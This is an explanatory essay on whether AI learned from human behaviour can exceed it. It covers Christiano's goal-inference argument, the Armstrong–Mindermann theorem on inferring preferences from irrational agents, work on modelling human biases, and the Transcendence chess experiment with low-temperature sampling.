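# Can AI trained on human judgment exceed it? The 2018 argument about human error, and the ways around it

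## The 2018 argument that imitation stops at human performance

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and its developers then usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. People set the standard in both stages, which raises the question of whether such a system can become better than the people it learned from, or whether it learns their mistakes along with their skill.

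Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put together a series of posts called *Value Learning* for the late 2018 launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. *Value Learning* argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system imitate that person. To do better, the system needs an *error model*, an account of how the person's choices or judgments depart from what the person wants or from what is true.

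Much depends on the kind of error. Random error varies between people or occasions, so combining many judgments cancels it out. Systematic error is a mistake that people share or that one person repeats in the same direction, and no amount of averaging removes it.

### Policies, rewards and ambitious value learning

A *policy* specifies what an agent would do in every situation. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how much somebody wants them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that earns a high score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the computer starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

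Working backwards is attractive because people are bad at writing reward functions by hand. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) starts from what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, as distinct from getting a computer to produce it. Small errors in a handwritten definition can lead to bad results. Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of an enormous number, so perhaps it could use data about people to pick out the right definition.

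*Ambitious value learning* is the strong version of that hope. It aims to learn from human behaviour a utility function good enough for a far more capable system to maximize. (Shah treats utility functions and reward functions as interchangeable, provided that either may depend on the whole history of events.) Much of the research on inverse reinforcement learning has the lower goal of *imitation*, which means training a system to produce what people would produce in the same situation. Imitation can at best match human performance, whereas ambitious value learning is supposed to exceed it. Shah warned readers early on that the series would argue against ambitious value learning because it is difficult and probably the wrong goal.

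He also assumed that the learner has unlimited computing power and unlimited data. An experimenter can even put a person into any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and record what the person does. These assumptions rule out several practical problems, such as a system acting on a half-learned utility function or meeting situations unlike its training data. Any difficulty that remains is not caused by a shortage of resources.

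### The easy goal inference problem

The central argument is older than the series. Paul Christiano first published *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* on a personal blog, and the reference list of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which Shah co-wrote, dates it to 2015. Shah reposted it at the start of November 2018 with an introductory note. Arbital's copy of the original has the same wording as the repost, so the text did not change in between. The argument therefore predates large language models, although people now read it as a 2018 argument.

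Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when the repost came out, begins with a plan for an AI system to watch what the user says and does, infer what the user prefers, and try to improve the world by those preferences, asking clarifying questions along the way. He likes this plan because researchers can start building such systems at once, and each failure gives them a concrete problem to work on. But he doubts one assumption, that a person is an imperfect rational agent with real values underneath that an observer can extract.

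To isolate that assumption, Christiano supposes that the observer has unlimited computation and the person's complete policy, in the form of a lookup table showing what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, in any reasonable format. This is the *easy goal inference problem*, where "easy" refers to the unlimited resources. It is another name for ambitious value learning with infinite data and computing power. Christiano thought the general case was still wide open, and that the problem would remain very hard even when the person makes simple decisions in a toy universe.

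Asking the person questions would not give the observer any new information. A question is one more observation and an answer is one more action, so the table already contains the person's reply to every possible question, but it doesn't mark which replies are wrong.

A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* raised a different worry about such a table. Someone who has had different experiences may be a different person with different values, so the entries may not describe a single set of values. Shah did not plan to address this in the series, but he suggested starting from the person as they are now and adding only later experiences. He conceded that anyone who thinks experience changes values this much has good reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI maximizes a utility function.

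### Why accuracy stops being a guide

In ordinary machine learning, the better of two models is the one that predicts the data more accurately. This rule works as long as the aim is to do what the person does. But a learner that followed it to the limit would perfectly predict the person's next move in every situation, including the bad moves, and a system that acted on those predictions would behave exactly as the person does. Christiano writes that the rule leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

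Inferring a utility function first does not by itself get a machine past human performance, as Shah (2018) explains in *Alignment Newsletter #31*. If the learner assumes that the person always acts optimally, it will look for a utility function that makes everything the person does optimal. A machine that maximizes this function then reproduces the person's behaviour, as direct imitation would.

To exceed human performance, the learner has to treat some human behaviour as mistaken. Shah gave an example in AXRP (2020), a podcast interview about the difficulty of learning from biased people. Offered one chocolate in thirty days or two in thirty-one, he would choose the two. Thirty days later, offered one chocolate now or two tomorrow, he might take the one. An accurate model of his behaviour predicts both choices. One explanation is that he wants two chocolates but gives in to temptation when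 the day comes. Another is that he wants a chocolate today, and his earlier self misjudged how much he would want it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so improving the model's predictions can't show which is right, yet a helpful machine would act differently under each. Stuart Armstrong's post, which follows Christiano's in the series, formalises this kind of ambiguity as a theorem.

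So any improvement has to come from the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair". It determines which parts of the person's policy the machine should throw out.

### What a simple error model can and cannot do

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning did have error models in 2015. Some assumed that the sensors recording the expert's behaviour were noisy. Others assumed that the expert chose at random with a bias towards better actions, and it is worth seeing how much this second assumption can accomplish. A common way to write it is

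P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

where P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, Q(s, a) is how good that action is by the person's own lights, and β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are pure chance. As β grows, slips become rare. An observer with the complete table knows every P, and can turn the formula round: the first of two actions is better than the second by ln(P₁/P₂)/β.

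Suppose a doctor sees the same case 100 times and prescribes drug A 80 times and drug B 20 times. The observer concludes that A is better by ln(4)/β, and a machine that always chooses the drug inferred to be better prescribes A every time. If the doctor prescribed B only through lapses of attention, the machine makes 100 good choices to the doctor's 80. But if B is the better drug and the doctor mostly prescribes A out of a habit formed in medical school, the machine is wrong 100 times and the doctor only 80. The observer can't tell these cases apart from the prescriptions, which are the same in both. This kind of error model removes random error but increases systematic error, so whether it helps depends on which kind the doctor makes, and the observer had to assume that.

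Christiano objects to these models because people are not rational agents with some noise added. Human decisions come from a complicated set of interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproductive success. Reproductive success is probably also the best principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, but it is clearly not what anyone wants a machine to pursue for them. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than completely modelling human behaviour.

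Nor can the usual methods learn the error model from examples, because there is nothing to score it against. A model of behaviour can be good or bad at predicting behaviour. For a model of mistakes to be good or bad in the same way, somebody would need to have labelled the mistakes. (Shah and his co-authors did later try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, which is the subject of their 2019 paper.)

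The question may also have no answer. Christiano could imagine cognitive science solving the problem, but thought it more likely to show that the question is ill-defined. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly argued that "true", when applied to a person's utility function, is a normative word that nobody knows how to turn into a procedure. Shah replied that one could in principle rank all possible courses of action and choose a utility function that makes the top one optimal, though he agreed that this assumes there is a best way to rank them. His reply shows that a target could exist, but not how anyone would recognise it.

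### Why driving is an exception

Christiano acknowledges that goal inference works in domains narrow enough that people act almost rationally and a simple error model is almost right, such as driving from one point to another. He contrasts this with designing a city, running a company and setting good policies, where the consequences of a decision spread well beyond any simple domain.

Driving still needs an error model, but a crude one happens to fit. A driver drifts slightly left and corrects, or brakes slightly late one day and slightly early the next, and a model that treats these errors as noise around a sensible plan is close to the truth. But if nearly everyone follows the car in front too closely, the same model will treat the short gap as something drivers want. A city planner's errors are more often systematic in this way. A planner who underestimates costs tends to do so on every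 project, and the results may take decades to come in.

Christiano thought inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains might serve as a building block for something larger, perhaps even without much complication, but not without new ideas. He asked researchers in the field to give more attention to modelling human mistakes, and to what happens when they look for a policy better than the one that produced the data.

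### The pressure to do better than people

This limit matters mainly if we want machines to decide better than people do. It applies to the quality of each decision, not to speed or price, so a faithful imitation of a good accountant would still be valuable if it were available at any hour for very little money.

The post says only that many important applications will require decisions better than those of the available experts, and that this is part of the promise of AI. Christiano gave a fuller reason in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, where he said that competitive pressure to develop AI "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". If property were perfectly secure, a cautious person could sit on their own land and take things slowly. In practice, faster technological progress brings a larger share of resources,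 even without violence, so people who go slowly while others hurry lose out. He soon qualified this, saying that people want nicer things next year even without rivals, and guessed that without competition the problem might still be about a third as large.

Three years later, in AXRP (2021), he explained why it would be hard to take work back from AI systems once people had handed it over. If delegating to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, individuals have no good way to opt out, and opting out together may be a very hard coordination problem. The same reasoning applies to a company that restricts itself to imitation while its competitors do not. This claim is about economics and politics, not about what a learner can infer, so someone could accept that imitation stops at human performance and still think that society should stop there too.

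### Three meanings of "superhuman"

"Better than people" can mean at least three things, and the argument has different force for each.

The weakest standard is *better than a typical person*. The newsletter in which Shah summarised Christiano's post also reported that an OpenAI system had met this standard by beating average human performance at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. That system earned reward for exploring unfamiliar states of the game, so it is not a counterexample to an argument about imitation. But imitation can also meet this standard, without any error model, if the person imitated is good enough. For example, a perfect copy of a chess grandmaster plays far better than most people.

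Christiano meant something closer to *better than the best person*, since he wrote of decisions that improve on those of available experts. By that standard, a copy of the best expert can at most tie. His argument considers one person with one table. It does not cover a system that learns from thousands of people who are each good at different things.

An AI's work can also be *better than any person can confirm*. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. How good an answer is doesn't determine whether people can confirm it. Chess programs are much stronger than any human player, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm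 this by looking at who won. A tax reform proposal might be only slightly better than what a good economist would write, and nobody might be able to tell. This is the hardest case for a system that learns from human judgments, because the people who would have to correct it cannot see the error.

### The premises, one at a time

The argument rests on four premises. They are separable, and a method that exceeds human performance presumably does so by breaking one of them.

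- The data are human behaviour. The table holds what a person would do, and it does not hold what would happen next, such as whether the patient recovered. Behaviour includes spoken judgments, but Christiano's discussion is mostly about people acting, which leaves open the possibility that people judge better than they act.
- The learner's target is that behaviour. Training counts a prediction as better the closer it comes to what the person would in fact do.
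- The system must outperform people. This is where competition comes in, and where it matters which sense of "superhuman" one has in mind.
- Nothing except an error model determines which behaviour to discard.

The last of these premises can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, an error model is an explicit component that a designer writes down or a program learns separately. The premise is then a factual claim, and a single system that surpassed its human sources without such a component would refute it. On the broad reading, an error model is any assumption about where people go wrong, even an unstated one, such as "rare answers are usually slips" or "people are right when they talk calmly about how they want their lives to go". Shah used the term broadly when he and Wei Dai, another writer on the Forum, discussed proposals for learning values. The broad reading makes the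 premise close to true by definition, so it is useful mainly for asking which assumption about human error each method relies on and whether that assumption is correct. Christiano's phrase about an explicit model of mistakes suggests the narrow reading, but his reasoning about accuracy supports the broad one better.

Language models learn from human text and do many things well, which is consistent with the argument. Christiano wrote in the same post that "business as usual" progress in AI would probably produce systems that predict human behaviour relatively well and emulate the performance of experts. He was interested in what one would still need to know about controlling such systems after learning how to build them. He expected models that could write like a competent lawyer. A model that writes better than the lawyers it learned from would be evidence against him, though one would still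 want to know what had corrected their mistakes.

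## Why behaviour alone does not show which actions were mistakes

Shah's choice between one chocolate and two has two explanations that predict the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proved more generally that an observer can explain anything a person does by any set of wants, as long as the observer is free to assume anything about how rational the person is.

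### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the observer the same advantage that Christiano did, complete knowledge of the person's policy. They then put a *planner* between what the person wants and what the person does. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. In symbols,

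p(R) = π

where R is the reward function (a score between −1 and 1 for each action in each situation), p is the planner and π is the policy. The observer knows π and wants to find R. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if applying p to R gives π.

Every reward function R belongs to some compatible pair, because R can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. An observer therefore cannot rule out any R from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

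Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build, because the policy is the only ingredient.

- A perfect planner with a reward fitted to every act. The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so the person has never made a mistake.
- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour regardless.
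- A planner and a reward that are both reversed in sign. The person hates everything they do, and the planner always picks the worst option available.

A machine that maximized the fitted reward would copy the person, which is the limit Christiano described. With zero reward, it would have no reason to choose one action over another. With the reversed reward, it would do anything except what the person does.

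Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Others disappear once the observer has watched a rational agent in enough different environments. But if the agent may be irrational in an unknown way, watching it in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

The damage can be large. *Regret* is how far the machine falls short of the best it could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward function. Suppose the machine must choose once between two actions, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth −1, so that choosing wrongly means a regret of 2. If the machine can't tell which action is which, it can toss a coin for an expected regret of 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues.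 Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible, and since behaviour alone rules out no reward function, that one could be the person's true one.

They present this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here the policy is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

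### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Impossibility results of this kind usually cause little trouble in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, but scientists manage well by preferring a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the same preference would pick out the right pair. They measured each pair's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

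Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter than that, because a few more lines of code would apply its planner to its reward and produce the policy. A few lines of code also turn the policy into any of the three pairs above, so those pairs are about as short as a compatible pair can be.

A sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what the person wants and where they go wrong, seems to need more, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one anchoring experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include a figure for the effect on each product. The policy alone doesn't supply these figures, because they depend on what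 would count as the unbiased price.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgments about rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. They also point out that thinkers have long looked for a simple rule without finding one. I would not put much weight on the second point, but the conclusion mostly holds without this step.

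If the sensible pair were as short as the others, they would tie on simplicity. Reversing both signs of the sensible pair also gives a compatible pair, and adds at most a couple of minus signs to its length. An observer who chose by length alone could therefore end up with a machine that maximizes the opposite of what the person wants, which is why the regret can be high.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that much the same result holds if slow programs count as more complex. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the perfect planner is already very simple, and limiting only the reward's complexity fails because a reward of zero is very simple too. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could then explain half of the person's behaviour by habit and the other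 half by fitted rewards. Programming languages also differ in what they can express briefly, so the proofs assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. A language could be designed to make the sensible pair the shortest, but its designer would already need to know which pair that was.

The observer needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a mistake or a value. This premise cannot come from observation alone. Examples include "People are usually somewhat good at getting what they want" and "What someone decides calmly counts for more than what they do when tempted."

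Looking inside a person's head may help, but it doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same call. Seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner would suggest which reward function is hers, but an observer would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the probability of winning.

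### 100 today or 120 in a month

Suppose someone takes 100 today over 120 in a month. One explanation is *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. If the person is otherwise perfectly patient but multiplies every later sum by 0.7, the 120 counts as 84, which is less than 100.

Another explanation is that the person is steadily impatient, with no bias. They multiply the value of money by a fixed discount factor for each month of waiting. Any factor below 100/120, or about 0.83, leads to the same choice. With a factor of 0.8, for example, the 120 counts as 96.

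More choices can tell these two people apart:

| Choice | Present bias (later sums × 0.7) | Steady impatience (× 0.8 per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 today or 120 in 1 month | 100 against 84: takes 100 | 100 against 96: takes 100 |
| 100 in 12 months or 120 in 13 months | 70 against 84: takes 120 | 6.9 against 6.6: takes 100 |
| 100 today or 150 in 12 months | 100 against 105: takes 150 | 100 against 10.3: takes 100 |

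Unlike the steadily impatient person, the present-biased person also changes their mind. A year after choosing the 120, they face a choice between 100 today and 120 in a month, and if they are allowed to choose again, they take the 100.

So data can distinguish between these two explanations, but both assume that the person wants the same thing throughout. Suppose instead that their wants change. This January they want to wait when next January comes, but by then they want the money at once. Each choice is then right given what the person wants when they make it. A reward function may depend on the date and on everything that has happened so far, so this explanation fits the reversal, but it would have fitted any other pattern of choices too.

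Offering people a way to restrict their later choices doesn't show which choices were mistakes either. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* distinguishes *naive* agents, who expect their future selves to share their present preferences, from *sophisticated* agents, who foresee the change and plan around it. A sophisticated person might pay to remove the later option of taking 100, which a steadily impatient person has no reason to do. But someone whose preferences really do change might also pay, to stop their later self from undoing the plan.

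The right help depends on which explanation is true. Suppose a savings account blocks the early withdrawal. If the 0.7 is a mistake, the present-biased person gains 20 each time. The steadily impatient person loses the equivalent of 4, because they get something worth 96 to them instead of 100. If the person's wants change, the account imposes the earlier self's wants on the later self. Similarly, if a lender offers 100 today for a repayment of 120 in a month, both the present-biased person and the impatient person accept, but the loan serves the impatient person and takes advantage of the other. Even calling the 0.7 a bias, and so placing it in the planner, is a normative assumption, because it could just as well be part of what the person wants.

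### Supplying the error model by assumption

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, usually by assuming that people are optimal or nearly so. Noisy rationality, the model behind the doctor example, is also called *Boltzmann rationality*. The method works very well if people really behave this way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a learner with the correct Boltzmann model will find a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

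The formula goes wrong when people repeat a mistake, as with the doctor's habit. Suppose waiting for the 120 is better for someone by 20, and β, the number for how reliably they pick the better option, is 0.05. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, that they take the 100 anyway, and about two in a million that they take it ten times out of ten. A learner looking for the most probable explanation will conclude that the person prefers 100 today. In his AXRP interview with Filan, Shah compared this to a coin that comes up tails every time the person is in the same situation. The learner can explain the behaviour much more easily by supposing that the person wanted the bad outcome.

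*Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational, meaning rational apart from random errors, can mislead a robot so badly that it would do better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. But a bias can be informative if the robot models it correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a robot that knows about the optimism can tell which reward they prefer.

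A more detailed error model starts from the fact that people can't plan very far ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2020) models a person as a planner with a limited and partly random search budget. The planner looks ahead until the budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. An observer can run this process for each possible goal and see which goal makes the observed actions most likely.

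One test of the limited-foresight model used a puzzle in which an agent must reach one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its key on the nearest door and get stuck. Eight people watched ten such attempts, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent was after. The limited-foresight model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average judgments, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann model, even though the Boltzmann model had access to the whole route in advance. When the limited-foresight model was applied to real players, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks, three quarters of the way through their attempts.

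Eight people is a very small sample, and the method needs a list of possible goals, which had between three and twenty entries in these experiments. The list supplies much of the necessary normative assumption, because it leaves out goals such as being stuck behind a door. The model also covers only planning errors, so somebody who plans well but gives in to temptation would still appear to want what they took.

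### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they replaced the planner with a neural network and adjusted both the network and the rewards in training until the two together reproduced the observed behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. Of the other five, one was naive about temptation, one was sophisticated about it, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. Each of the six also had a noisy version. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers had a perfect planner maximize it and measured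 what share of the maximum possible true reward the planner collected.

The method assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, because an agent that maximises reward R behaves identically to one that minimises reward −R. With only this assumption, the jointly trained version scored 2.6%, about what a random reward function would score. The problem described by the theorem therefore arose in practice, and the method needed one of two further assumptions.

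One assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then let it adapt to the demonstrator, which raised the average score to 86.4%. The other assumption was that the learner already knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. The researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, and the network learned the biases from those and inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000. This network averaged 89.5%. Networks trained to model a fixed type of demonstrator averaged 67.0% when that type was optimal and 79.7% when it was Boltzmann-rational.

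Shah told Filan that he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did. Filan suggested that an experimenter could sometimes know real people's rewards, for example by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one, whatever the person thinks of money. But this method covers only a narrow range of what people want.

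The paper's conclusion is lukewarm because a neural network plans less well than an exact algorithm. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned planners scored roughly ten points less. The exact planner also beat both learning methods on every noiseless biased demonstrator, although it made no allowance for their biases. But it did far worse on most of the noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7% on the noisy overconfident agent, where the learned planners scored 79% and 86%.

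Ignoring the biases probably did so little harm because an agent that takes a strange route to the best square still shows the observer which square is best. The biases that matter most for surpassing people lead them to the wrong destination, but the experiments mostly tested biases that affect only the route. The experiments also used no human data, and the paper concedes that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. By the time of the interview, Shah was not at all convinced that the method would matter for aligning very capable AI, though he still thought that such systems would have to account for human biases somehow.

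### How far a slightly wrong error model misleads

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly a small error in the model grows. With the present-biased person, it can become very large. Suppose a machine sees only choices between money today and money in a month, and assumes the person's impatience is steady. The person is indifferent between 100 today and about 143 in a month, so the machine infers a monthly discount factor of 0.7. This predicts every choice of that kind perfectly. But over twelve months the factor compounds to 0.7¹², or about 0.014. The machine would turn down 7,000 in a year to get the person 100 today, although the person would have waited the year for 150. A single question about a longer delay would expose the error.

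Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The first concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions. However closely the assumed model is required to match a person's true behaviour, there is a possible person for whom the model meets that requirement but the inferred reward is still badly wrong. The error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance between two sets of reward parameters. The proof constructs such a person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely to happen in practice.

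Their encouraging theorem puts a limit on the expected error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. If the condition holds, every improvement in the error model tightens the limit on the error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation tasks that violate the condition. But in their experiments, which included human players of a spacecraft landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

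Skalse and Abate object to how this work measures error. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for waiting are very close as numbers, but a machine that maximizes the first will do the opposite of one that maximizes the second. They also object that the theorems assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined which kinds of wrong model each method can tolerate, but it could only class two reward functions as equivalent or not. The 2024 paper uses a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Using this distance, they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

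The two groups are partly answering different questions. Skalse and Abate call a model robust only if it guarantees a small error for every reward function under consideration, and a model can fail that test while doing well on most of them. Hong and colleagues limit the average error over datasets for people who satisfy their condition. That may be enough for a system that recommends films. If a very capable system is going to strongly optimize the inferred reward, a guarantee for every reward function matters more, and the results on it are discouraging.

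### How people manage to read each other

People infer each other's goals every day and do it tolerably well. Even 18-month-old children will help an adult whose plan has failed, which means they have some idea of what the adult was trying to do. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so how do people manage it?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share normative assumptions. Observers who watch the same behaviour often agree on what the person wanted, and they would have no reason to agree if they had no assumptions in common.

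Some experiments indicate a few of these assumptions. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the limited-foresight model so that an agent could also confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it hadn't intended. In the gem puzzle, observers recognised that an agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door towards it, although they could see that the agent had just made the gem unreachable. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted at that point towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key. When an agent built the word "paer", observers thought it was trying to spell "pear". Across the 16 gem puzzles, the extended model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgment of 18 people. A simpler model in which the only mistakes were unintended actions did slightly better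 on the puzzles that contained them, but much worse on mistaken plans.

People seem to assume that others have ordinary goals, look only a few steps ahead and occasionally slip. They also use the size of a detour to judge what kind of mistake someone made. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan. A programmer can write assumptions like these into a machine. People express many more of them in ordinary language, so some researchers look to language models as a source.

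However, agreement between observers shows only that they share assumptions, not that the assumptions are right. The experimenters in the gem puzzle knew the true goal and could check. Nobody can check in the same way whether a person who takes 100 today is weak-willed or simply wants the money. The mistakes in these experiments were also ones any onlooker would recognise, but people have discovered many cognitive biases only recently and tend to overlook their own. A planner who underestimates the cost of a new railway will not look mistaken to colleagues who would have given the same figure.

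## How a predictor of human text can outperform the people it learned from

Christiano's argument covers a single person, but a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, who make different mistakes. If their correct answers agree, the model might do better than any of them, even though nobody has told it which answers are wrong.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model trained only to imitate several sources can score higher than the best of them. They call this outcome transcendence.

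### Why faithful imitation scores only the average

In their setup, each question goes to one of k sources at random, and the model learns to predict the answers. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, so the model ends up matching the average of the sources:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) · (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x))

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that source i gives answer y to question x. R(f) is the average reward of someone who answers according to f. Averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

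R(f̂) = (1/k) · (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ))

A group's average score can't exceed its highest score. If three people score 60, 70 and 80 on a test, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 70 on average. This result, the paper's Proposition 1, is stricter than Christiano's limit, because a perfect copy of a mixed group does worse than the group's best member.

The proof assumes that the model gives each answer in proportion to its probability, and developers don't have to use a model that way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how a program picks one. A common formula is

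P_τ(y) ∝ P(y)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. As τ approaches zero, the program picks the most probable answer almost every time, which is called *low-temperature sampling*. (The proofs in the paper use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Low-temperature sampling works like a vote among the sources, because the most probable answer is the one with the most combined support. A low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the vote's winner scores better, on average, than the best source (Proposition 2).

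Suppose ten specialists each know a different tenth of the questions on a test and guess among ten options on the rest. Each scores 19%, with 10 points from their own field and 9 from guessing. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer has a probability of 0.19 and each wrong answer has 0.09. A model that learns these probabilities and samples from them also scores 19%. At a low temperature, it picks the most probable answer and scores 100%, even though the wrong answers together hold 81% of the probability. Proposition 4 generalizes this example.

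The specialists have to know different things. If the same person were right on every question, the model could only tie with that person.

A model can also outperform the person it learned from when that person is its only source. Proposition 3 concerns someone who knows every answer but sometimes picks at random. A model that learns from this person and always gives the most probable answer makes no mistakes. Low-temperature sampling would also correct the errors of the doctor who prescribes the worse drug only through lapses of attention, as the noisy-rationality formula did.

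Christiano's premise is that only an error model determines which behaviour to discard. If an error model has to be an explicit component for mistakes, the premise is false, because these models have none. It can still be true if an assumption about mistakes also counts as an error model, since anyone who lowers the temperature is assuming that rare answers are usually mistakes.

### The chess experiment

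Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on records of human games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The networks never saw the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

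Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 network. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points higher than an opponent should score more than 90%, so the gain over the 1000-rated players is large. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as Proposition 1 predicts.

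Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game. The researchers took 100 games that the network limited to 1000 had played against the weakest Stockfish, and compared its moves with moves drawn at a temperature of 1 in the same positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

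The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They measured how much the moves varied in common positions and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose.

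That is fairly weak support. Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measure mainly covers openings and endgames, and there were only three sets of games to compare. It's also possible that a small network that plays without seeing the board can't get past about 1500, whoever it learns from.

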